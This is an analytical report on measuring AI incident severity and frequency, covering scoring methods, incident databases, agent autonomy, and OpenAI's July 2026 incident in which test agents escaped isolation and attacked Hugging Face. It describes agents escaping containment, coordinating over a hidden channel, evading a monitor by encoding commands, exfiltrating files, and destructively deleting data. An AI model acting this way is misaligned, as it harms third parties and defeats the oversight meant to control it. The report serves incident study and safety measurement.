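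The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the duty to report an incident depends on a law's wording. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the company to get the answers to a test. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report this under the state laws, because nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. They object that a regulator often can't settle such questions until it has a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, and by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

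### Three cases on two scales

FMEA and AIVSS give different results for three cases from earlier sections: Air Canada's false promise of a refund, a data exposure at Meta after an employee followed an agent's advice, and the deletion of PocketOS's database.

The FMEA ranks below use the first team's scales. Only the refund's severity rank is based on a documented amount, C$650.88. The cost to PocketOS and its customers is not public, and Meta's exposure has no obvious price, so those two severity ranks are guesses. The occurrence ranks assume that such failures happen once in 100, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks. Detection here means the chance of stopping the failure before it does harm.

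| Case | S | O | D | RPN | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund promise | 3 | 8 | 9 | 216 | 1.9 (low) |
| Meta exposure | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 | 4.4 (medium) |
| PocketOS deletion | 6 | 5 | 10 | 300 | 9.6 (critical) |

AIVSS does not fit any of the three well, because it scores flaws that an attacker could exploit. For PocketOS, the calculation uses a factor sum of 7.5 and the 8.7 from OWASP's closest example, which involves leftover administrator credentials. The other two systems only wrote text, so their calculations start from a CVSS score of 0, with factor sums of 2 for a simple question-answering chatbot and 4.5 for Meta's agent. All three calculations use the default values for T and M. An assessor who treated the exposed data at Meta as the result of a technical flaw would start from a much higher CVSS score.

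PocketOS ranks first under both methods, but the order of the other two differs. The refund promise ranks second under FMEA because it happens often and nobody reads the answer before the customer does. It ranks last under AIVSS, which has no term for frequency and gives almost no points to the chatbot because the chatbot cannot act. The FMEA order is sensitive to small scoring changes, since raising Meta's severity by one level would produce a tie at 216.

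FMEA and AIVSS differ more once a safeguard is in place. Under FMEA, Railway's 48-hour delay might lower the detection rank for PocketOS from 10 to 2 and the RPN from 300 to 60, well below the other two cases. Under AIVSS, even a strong safeguard can lower the score by only a third, so PocketOS would score 6.5 and still rank as the most severe. FMEA seems more accurate here, because a deletion the owner can cancel for two days is less serious than a data exposure nobody can undo.

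All three cases appear to fall below the legal thresholds, so the thresholds would not distinguish between them. Refund chatbots, in-house technical assistants and coding agents are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. None of the cases involved the injuries, billion-dollar damage or deception that would meet SB 53's thresholds. A company that tracked only reportable incidents would have no record of any of the three.

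### What the scores leave out

The MIT tracker would grade the refund mainly as a financial loss and the Meta exposure as a privacy infringement. These grades give no way to compare the two incidents, since Mylius does not claim that a level means the same in each category. Yet the tracker's search page has a list of incidents by malicious actors, "most severe first", that ranks each incident by its highest grade in any category (MIT AI Risk Repository). This treats a severe privacy breach as equal to a severe injury. An FMEA severity rank includes the same kind of judgement without showing it. Somebody has to decide how much money a leaked diagnosis is worth, and if a company publishes its grades by category, readers can at least decide for themselves.

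Small losses are easy to overlook if each counts as a separate incident. In the earlier calculation, an airline's chatbot misled 445 customers at a total cost of about C$290,000, but no customer lost more than C$651. The tracker rates individual incidents and, as its makers acknowledge, does not capture harm that builds up across many of them. FMEA captures this harm better because its formula includes frequency. An assessor can also combine the cases before grading them, as Europe's financial rules require for computer failures with a shared cause. This would raise the airline's losses from severity 3 to 6, though also counting the number of cases under occurrence would inflate the result.

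Near misses get the lowest grade on a scale of actual harm. The tracker's negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Without Railway's off-site copies, the same request at PocketOS would have received a much worse grade. A company could give each incident two grades, one for the harm it did and one for what it would plausibly have done with worse luck. The second grade is a guess, but it is often more useful for deciding what to fix.

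Harm to people outside the transaction is the hardest to score. CVSS counts effects on "subsequent systems", which means other computers, so it leaves out customers who arrive to find no rental car. The score for PocketOS would be the same if nobody had been travelling that weekend. In an FMEA, the team decides whose losses to include, and a software company may count losses to its own customers, the rental firms, but forget those firms' customers. The EU's definition is broader and covers harm to any person, but only if the harm is serious.

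Many published ratings don't use any of these methods. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate twelve examples of agent failures, five as critical and seven as high. They say the ratings are their own illustrative judgements, based on how far the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how autonomous the agent was and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. These criteria are reasonable, but the paper doesn't grade each one separately, so readers can't work out how they led to any rating. No example is rated below high, because the ratings assume a typical high-stakes use. An agent that sends spam to get more email responses is rated critical, while one that deletes active files because their names match "old" is rated high. Baude, who lost a year of lecture notes until Dropbox restored them, might have rated the deletion as more severe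 than the spam.

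## What incident records show and cannot show

The FMEA scores for the refund promise, the Meta exposure and the PocketOS deletion relied on guesses about how often such failures happen. Public collections of incidents can show that a kind of failure occurs, and often how it came about. But they can't be used on their own to calculate how often it happens, because they don't include the total number of uses.

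### How an event becomes a record

A record in the AI Incident Database begins when someone submits a document, usually a news article. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that the document describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, that there was harm or a credible near miss, that the system helped cause it, and that the evidence is adequate. To judge cause, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. If the event passes these checks, they attach the document to an existing incident or open a new one with its own number.

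The editors record what sources allege and do not investigate each claim. They normally exclude mistakes that never leave a test or a private draft, demonstrations of attacks that harm nobody, and outages without serious consequences. The database therefore can't show how often people catch mistakes in time. For example, an invented citation can become an incident if a lawyer files it in a brief, but it won't be recorded if the lawyer notices it before filing.

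AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has editors who select cases by hand from public sources, but it includes controversies as well as incidents. In the June 2026 snapshot used for the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy, it had about 2,250 entries, about 50% more than the AI Incident Database.

The OECD's monitor is automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then summarizes each relevant event and gives reasons for classifying it as an incident or a hazard. At the end of October 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

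Many of these entries describe no harm. The monitor lists Poland's purchase of military drones as a hazard because the drones could plausibly cause harm later. It also lists a public call by the heads of AI companies to slow down development as a hazard, twice under the same date. It classes an AI-guided injection into a live mouse's brain as an incident, although its summary reports no harm. Two entries with the same date describe a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one as the result of the thieves' use of AI and the other as involving no AI. These few odd entries aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but the total is better read as a count of news events about AI harm and risk than as a count of harms.

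The monitor's total can also fall. Judging by the dates of the newest entries, OECD listed about 17,629 events on 14 September 2026 but only about 17,048 two days later, perhaps because it had merged or removed some. The monitor's average growth up to the end of October was about 23 entries a day counting from the first figure, or 37 counting from the second.

### Why the number of records rises

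The AI Incident Database contained just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. By late November 2026, its incident numbers had reached at least 1836, according to its *Large language model developers* page. The actual count is somewhat lower because editors retire a number when they merge two records.

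Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, publishes regular summaries of new incidents. The table's figures come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and the instalments he published in February and August 2026. The figures for February to April and for the most recent months come from gaps in the numbering.

| Period | New incident numbers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
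| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to late November 2026 | at least 218 | about 55 |

The database is clearly growing faster than it was a year ago. To see what this could mean, it helps to break the number of records into parts:

records = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported × share of reports that editors add

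A change in the number of incident records does not by itself show whether each use of AI has become safer or more dangerous. Suppose that, over two years, people use AI three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to do harm, and journalists report 2% of harms instead of 1%. The number of records triples (3 × ½ × 2), although each use has become safer. The number would also triple if use and press coverage stayed constant and each use became three times as likely to do harm.

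There is some evidence about the later terms in the formula. Atherton told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The OECD reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is consistent with journalists simply writing more about AI, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer, because AI news also includes product launches and share prices.

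Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. In mid-2026, reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search that country's press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo. The database added 39 more incidents in that period than in the previous three months, so Atherton's search may explain over a third of the increase. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

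The search was still worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored. Atherton and McGregor expect the records to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. PocketOS is in the public record because its founder wrote about the deletion, but a company that quietly restored its database from a backup would probably not be.

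### What one record counts

Even in a complete database, the number of incidents would be a poor measure of harm, because one record can represent very different amounts of it. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, which counts as one incident, the same as a single fake video of a politician.

Paeth and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show the difficulty of dating and counting incidents. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because even a small chance of a false answer can affect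 thousands of people when millions use the same product.

The database groups repeated failures as "variants", which are separate events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Editors can record only the repetitions they hear about. If an airline's chatbot misled 445 customers and only one of them went to a tribunal, the database would most likely contain one incident and no variants.

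### Trends by type of harm

The total number of incidents can hide opposite trends among different types of incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which grades severity, also sorts the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk. According to Booth, reports of people using AI maliciously, mainly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of problems in how people interact with AI, including chatbots encouraging delusions, were also rising, but reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

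The overall growth in incidents is therefore a poor guide to how failures of assistants and agents are changing. A deepfake tool used in a scam usually does what its user wants, so it hasn't failed in the way that Air Canada's chatbot or PocketOS's agent did. Atherton put only 11 of the 148 incidents from May to July in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. Other groups, such as the one for false citations, include some assistant failures, but failures of assistants and agents are still a minority of the incidents.

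Some of the eightfold rise is probably real, given its size and the fact that deepfakes have become cheaper and more convincing. The fall in discrimination reports is harder to interpret, because discrimination by an algorithm often shows up only in statistics on many decisions, and journalists may have shifted their attention to chatbots. A language model sorts the reports, and Booth noted in January 2026 that the method had not yet been fully validated. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, is helping to develop a way of interpreting the reports that borrows from disease surveillance, where officials must also determine whether a rise in cases reflects more illness or more testing.

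### The Agent Incident Registry

The general databases were not designed to record how an agent fails. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry for this purpose and froze it for analysis on 5 September 2026. It covers events that became public from 2022 onwards. They built it as follows:

1. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, the press and court records. This gave 602 candidates.
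2. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.
3. They required every record to have a web page that they could retrieve and a verbatim quotation supporting the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.
4. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked every record.

The second person to label the records could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed independently. A quotation shows only that a source made a claim, which may be false. Kumar and colleagues have high confidence in 457 of the records and medium confidence in the other 30, which rely on secondary reports.

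The labels describe who acted, how the event came to light, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. In 380 records the AI system acted, in 69 it was the target, and in 36 a person acted on its output. The other two involved only a response that someone had elicited from a system. Of the 36 cases in which a person acted on the output, 31 involved realised harm. Bad advice rarely becomes news until somebody has followed it, so this high share doesn't mean that advice is especially dangerous.

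Most of the analysis concerns the 336 records in which a generative system acted, which excludes machines such as self-driving cars that run on other kinds of AI. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This is the share of published events that did harm, not the chance that an agent does harm, and it depends heavily on who publishes. One security research website supplied 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site the share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%.

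### Does autonomy make harm more likely?

Kumar and colleagues also give each record one of four levels of autonomy, based on what the system did in the event, not on how its maker advertised it. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, counts as an assistant case because Copilot retrieved the hostile email while answering a user. An approval-gated system must wait for a person's consent before an important action. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several commands without approval but within a task its user had set. A bot that continuously chose and published posts without a person checking them counts as fully autonomous.

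The share of records with realised harm rises from 8% for both assistants and approval-gated systems to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This rise may be weaker evidence that autonomy causes harm than it appears. The table below splits the same 336 records by how the event came to light. Each cell gives the number of records with realised harm out of the total.

| How the event came to light | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
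|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempt | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

At every level of autonomy, most real attacks and accidents involved harm, while reported weaknesses and demonstrations almost never did. The levels differ mainly in the share of records that are real attacks or accidents. This share is 8% for assistants and for approval-gated systems, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones, and the share of records with realised harm follows a similar pattern. Among accidents alone, harm was slightly less common for fully autonomous systems (81%) than for assistants (100%),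 but only four of the accident records involve assistants, too few for a meaningful comparison.

Such a pattern can arise even when assistants and autonomous agents are equally dangerous. Suppose that each cause ten harmful events, and that security researchers find 90 weaknesses in assistants, which are widely sold and easy to test, but only ten in agents. Harm then appears in 10% of the assistant records and 50% of the agent records, purely because the researchers spent more time on assistants.

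Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of the four kinds of event. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so most of the increase disappears.

That does not show that autonomy is harmless either. Accidents without consequences seldom become public, so whether an event appears in the first two rows depends partly on whether it did harm. If autonomous systems cause more accidents, those rows would contain more records for them, and holding the mix constant would hide the increase. The figures for approval-gated systems are especially weak, because only two of their 25 records are of attacks or accidents. The registry can't settle the question without data on how many tasks systems at each level carried out and how risky those tasks were.

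### Failures without an attacker

The registry's 92 failures without an attacker are probably its most useful part for companies worried about accidents. They include agents that ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to. Nearly all 92 failures did harm, but that again mostly reflects which failures become public.

Nearly half of these failures didn't involve a generative system. Subtracting the generative records leaves 44 in which a physical machine, such as a vehicle or a robot, failed without generative AI. The table above shows 38 in which a generative system acted, 34 of them with realised harm. So only some of the failures in the headline number are evidence about accidents by agents like PocketOS's.

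Kumar and colleagues compare these failures with InjecAgent, a benchmark that combines 17 tools a user might call with 62 instructions an attacker might plant. Each of the resulting 1,054 cases hides the attacker's instruction in text that a tool returns and tests whether the agent follows it, so none tests whether an agent would fail without an attack. Kumar and colleagues map the cases to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

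InjecAgent was designed to study planted instructions, so this isn't a fault in it. It becomes a problem if a company treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe to run unsupervised. A test for accidents would have to vary the agent's workload, permissions, system state and recovery options, without any hostile text. One such test might be to give an agent a password that doesn't work, leave a key with broader access in a nearby file, and see whether the agent stops to ask.

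Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. This gives them a commercial reason to make agent failures look common and existing tests look inadequate, which could have unintentionally biased how they collected and labelled the data. A corrections process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running when they froze the data. However, they repeatedly warn against using the registry to estimate risk or rank vendors, and they publish the figures that undermine their most striking comparison. Readers can also easily confirm the gap in InjecAgent from the benchmark itself.

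### Counting against a denominator

A company that logs everything its agents do can count the uneventful sessions as well as the failures. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, for signs that the agent was working against its instructions. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

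Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It caught, for example, agents that encoded commands to get them past a monitor and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, one moderate alert occurred for every 20,000 to 90,000 sessions. The rate for ordinary work must be lower, since employees provoked many of the alerts on purpose. No public database has the data for even this rough an estimate.

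The zero also carries information. When nothing happens in *N* independent trials, a standard 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*N*. But the monitor may not catch everything. If it detects a share *s* of the most serious cases, the bound becomes

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (s × N)

With 20 million sessions, this is about one in 6.7 million if the monitor is perfect, and about one in 670,000 if it catches only one serious case in ten. The figure depends on *s*, which cannot be determined from a count of alerts.

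There are several reasons to think that *s* is below one. Slightly less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, was not monitored. That could be up to 20,000 sessions out of 20 million, and unusual set-ups may well be riskier than standard ones. The monitor belonged to the same model family as many of the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots, or in the worst case helped to conceal what they did. An OpenAI researcher responded that other monitors, including older models, also check the sessions.

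OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. This is reassuring but a fairly weak test, because employees and the monitor could miss the same subtle problem. A better test would be to plant a few hundred known failures among ordinary sessions and count how many the monitor finds.

The monitor is also designed to detect signs that an agent is working against someone, so it may miss an agent that edits the wrong customer's record because two names match. The figures are therefore of little use for studying honest mistakes, which caused much of the harm in the earlier cases. They also come from coding by staff at an AI company, who presumably notice trouble sooner than most customers would.

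An incident rate applies only to the models and tasks it was measured on. Later in 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI paused an internal model after monitored use revealed behaviour that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI then replayed some of the problematic sessions with a new monitor, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour but still missed some actions that the company judged low in severity. The break-in at Hugging Face that July happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a clean record in ordinary coding would have been little help in predicting it.

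### What a comparable record would contain

To compare failure rates and severity between companies or products, each record would need at least:

- the number of similar tasks in the same period, including those in which nothing went wrong
- the model, its version and the type of task
- what the system could read and change, and which actions needed approval
- whether an attacker was involved
- when the failure happened, when someone noticed, and how it came to light
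- the loss to each affected party, including people outside the company
- what could be undone, how long this took and what it cost
- which safeguards were in place and whether each one worked, with near misses included

Public sources rarely provide enough detail about a system's tools, its safeguards or the harm it caused. In the Agent Incident Registry, the field for the tools a system could use is marked unknown in all 487 records, and 390 records have no information on whether safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues found too little information on reversibility and financial loss to analyse either. The missing information is in companies' own logs, so better editing can't fill these gaps. More reports would not be enough by themselves either. NASA has long collected voluntary reports of aviation safety problems, and it states that they cannot be used to estimate how often such problems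 occur.

Suppose two companies did share such records, and company A's agents made 12 wrong deletions in 3 million tasks while company B's made 2 in 200,000. A has six times as many incidents, but its rate is 4 per million tasks and B's is 10 per million. Even this comparison is uncertain because there are so few incidents. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2 to 7 per million for A and 1 to 36 per million for B.

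The difference in severity could be much clearer. If A reversed every deletion within an hour, at a cost of $500 each, it would lose a fifth of a cent per task. If B had no backups and each deletion cost it $200,000, it would lose $2 per task, a thousand times as much. A public database would probably contain B's two deletions and none of A's, because journalists rarely report on files that are restored within an hour.

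## How scope and autonomy enlarge the impact

Company B lost $200,000 with each deletion because its agents could delete data that nobody could restore. Nobody could have learned this from the agents' level of autonomy alone. Scope and autonomy both limit how much damage an agent can do, and either can be high while the other is low. For example, an agent may run all night without harming anyone if it can only read a public price list, while one that asks before every command can still destroy a database with the first command its user approves.

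An agent's mistakes in a set of records add up until someone notices them, but its scope sets a ceiling:

records damaged ≤ the smaller of S and r × t

Here S is the number of records the agent can change, r is the number it changes per hour, and t is the number of hours until a person next checks. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions and wrongly changes 200 records an hour in a table of 3,000. It would damage 1,600 records in an eight-hour night. Over a 60-hour weekend it would damage all 3,000, and only the size of the table would limit the damage.

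When a single command deletes the whole table, r is so high that the time until the next check hardly matters. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a check every minute could have come too late to stop it.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical task, cleaning up duplicate customer records.

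| Level | User's role | Division of work | Cleaning up duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | A clerk asks the agent to compare two entries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work | The clerk handles difficult names while the agent handles exact matches |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for information and preferences | The agent asks which of two addresses to trust |
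| 4 | Approver | The agent works by itself and asks for consent at certain points | The agent asks before it deletes a batch |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works without the user, who can watch | The clerk reads a log the next morning |

The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The essay also separates autonomy from access to tools. It gives the example of an agent that processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision, which is highly autonomous but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

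An agent's autonomy level is therefore a poor guide to danger unless you also know its scope. In the table, the level 4 agent can delete the same records as the level 5 agent if the clerk approves a bad batch.

In the essay, the "user" can also be another AI agent. In Anthropic's vending business, Claudius asked another agent, Seymour Cash, to approve lenient treatment of customers, and Cash agreed about eight times out of nine. Those requests would arguably count as level 4, although no person approved them.

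### How people supervise agents in practice

The same product can run at different levels of autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval for each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions.

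Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work well for mistakes that unfold slowly, but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

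The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. Their length fell somewhat after mid-January. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious tasks. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

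Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. Claude classified the calls, because privacy restrictions kept Anthropic's staff from reading them:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

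People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls on complex ones. The true figures could be higher, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. But the figures could also include people who approve everything without reading it.

Reversibility is hard to judge from a single call. Whether the PocketOS deletion was reversible depended on off-site backups that PocketOS's founder didn't know about.

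Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, where risk means how much harm could follow if something went wrong. Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Risk was low in the vast majority of cases, autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both.

| Kind of call | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records for a user | 4.4 | 3.2 |
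| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The riskier work in these examples had less autonomy, but Anthropic chose the examples as extremes, so they don't establish a general pattern. Calls in one group, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, built hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many calls of this kind were tests. The risk score of 2.2 for trading seems low if the money was real, which Anthropic could not determine. Because the scores are averages, they can also hide a rare disaster within a group.

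### Why 0.8% can be a large number

In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. If people were involved in these as often as in other calls, about 2,200 had no human involvement. The real number may be lower, since people are probably more likely to require approval for actions they cannot undo.

A task can also take many calls. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice, they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, which would leave many tasks with none.

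Most irreversible actions do no harm. Most emails to customers, for example, are supposed to be sent. The 0.8% is the share of calls that could not be undone if they were mistakes. If a company's agents make a million calls a month, about 8,000 would be irreversible at that rate. If one in a thousand of those were wrong, the company would have eight mistakes a month that it could not undo.

Agent use has grown since then. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 found that users averaged 20 hours a week with the product. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures don't show whether the 0.8% share is still accurate, but if it is, doubling the number of calls would double the number of irreversible actions.

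The share of irreversible actions could also rise. Nearly half the tool calls in the February sample were for software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of their files. Agents are now spreading to fields such as sales and finance, where restoring an earlier version can't undo a sent email or a payment.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Two things have to happen before an agent affects something outside its permitted scope. The agent has to try, and its environment has to let the attempt succeed. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes this as

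e = a × b

where *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, *b* is the chance that such an attempt takes effect, and *e* is the chance of an out-of-scope effect. At PocketOS, *b* was high because the agent had found a key to the live system.

Suppose an agent makes such an attempt in 1% of its runs, and the environment lets 10% of the attempts through. A single run then has a 0.1% chance of an out-of-scope effect. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such effect in *N* runs is

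1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing on each run, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about 63%. A company that tried the agent 50 times first would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures, so a short trial is weak evidence about a year of use.

Tightening permissions until only 1% of attempts succeed would lower the risk over 1,000 runs from 63% to about 10%, as would using a model that tried a tenth as often. Bouke cautions that *a* and *b* are not fully separate, because what an agent tries depends on its environment and on which earlier attempts failed.

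A single run can include many attempts, so longer runs can be more dangerous even when each attempt is equally safe. The risk also depends on how readily the agent gives up. For example, an agent might be given a task that is impossible within the permitted scope, with a 0.1% chance at each attempt of causing an out-of-scope effect and a 1% chance of stopping to report the problem. With no limit on attempts, the chance that it eventually causes such an effect is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If the chance of stopping is only 0.1% per attempt, the risk rises to 50%. If the agent never stops, it is certain to cause an out-of-scope effect eventually, though a limit of 100 attempts would reduce the chance to about 10%.

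### When runs are not independent

Runs of the same model on the same servers are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents a day. On 99 days out of 100, its server is set up correctly and no out-of-scope attempt can succeed. On the remaining day, an administrator's mistake gives each run a 10% chance of an out-of-scope effect.

The average chance per run is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one effect on a given day is now about 1% instead of 63%. On a day when it happens, about 100 agents cause an effect at once. A company that can repair one wrong deletion a day may not survive a hundred in an afternoon. A clean record is also less reassuring, since the company has a 74% chance of going a 30-day month without any effects.

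A shared model can have the same result as a shared server, because a request that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Bouke notes that, however the runs depend on each other, the chance of at least one effect is between the chance for a single run and *N* times that chance. For 1,000 runs at 0.1% each, that range is 0.1% to 100%.

These limits assume that each run's chance of failure stays the same. Agents that exchange information can raise that chance, because once one agent has found a way past a restriction, the others can use it too.

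### The Hugging Face incident

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a software weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. For the test, it had also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

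OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two worked at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unapproved channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 took part in the attack.

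The agents' runs were far from independent. Of 533 agents active on the channel during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. It continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

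Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, although OpenAI and Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents believed the scoring would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

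### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
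- **5 July:** Staff investigated an outage and found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data.
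- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. A day later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved nine days after Hugging Face's systems were first compromised. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI has not released the exact instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't judge whether the wording contributed to the intrusion.

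### Access and actual damage

The agents gained far more access than they used. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for several of the company's internal services.

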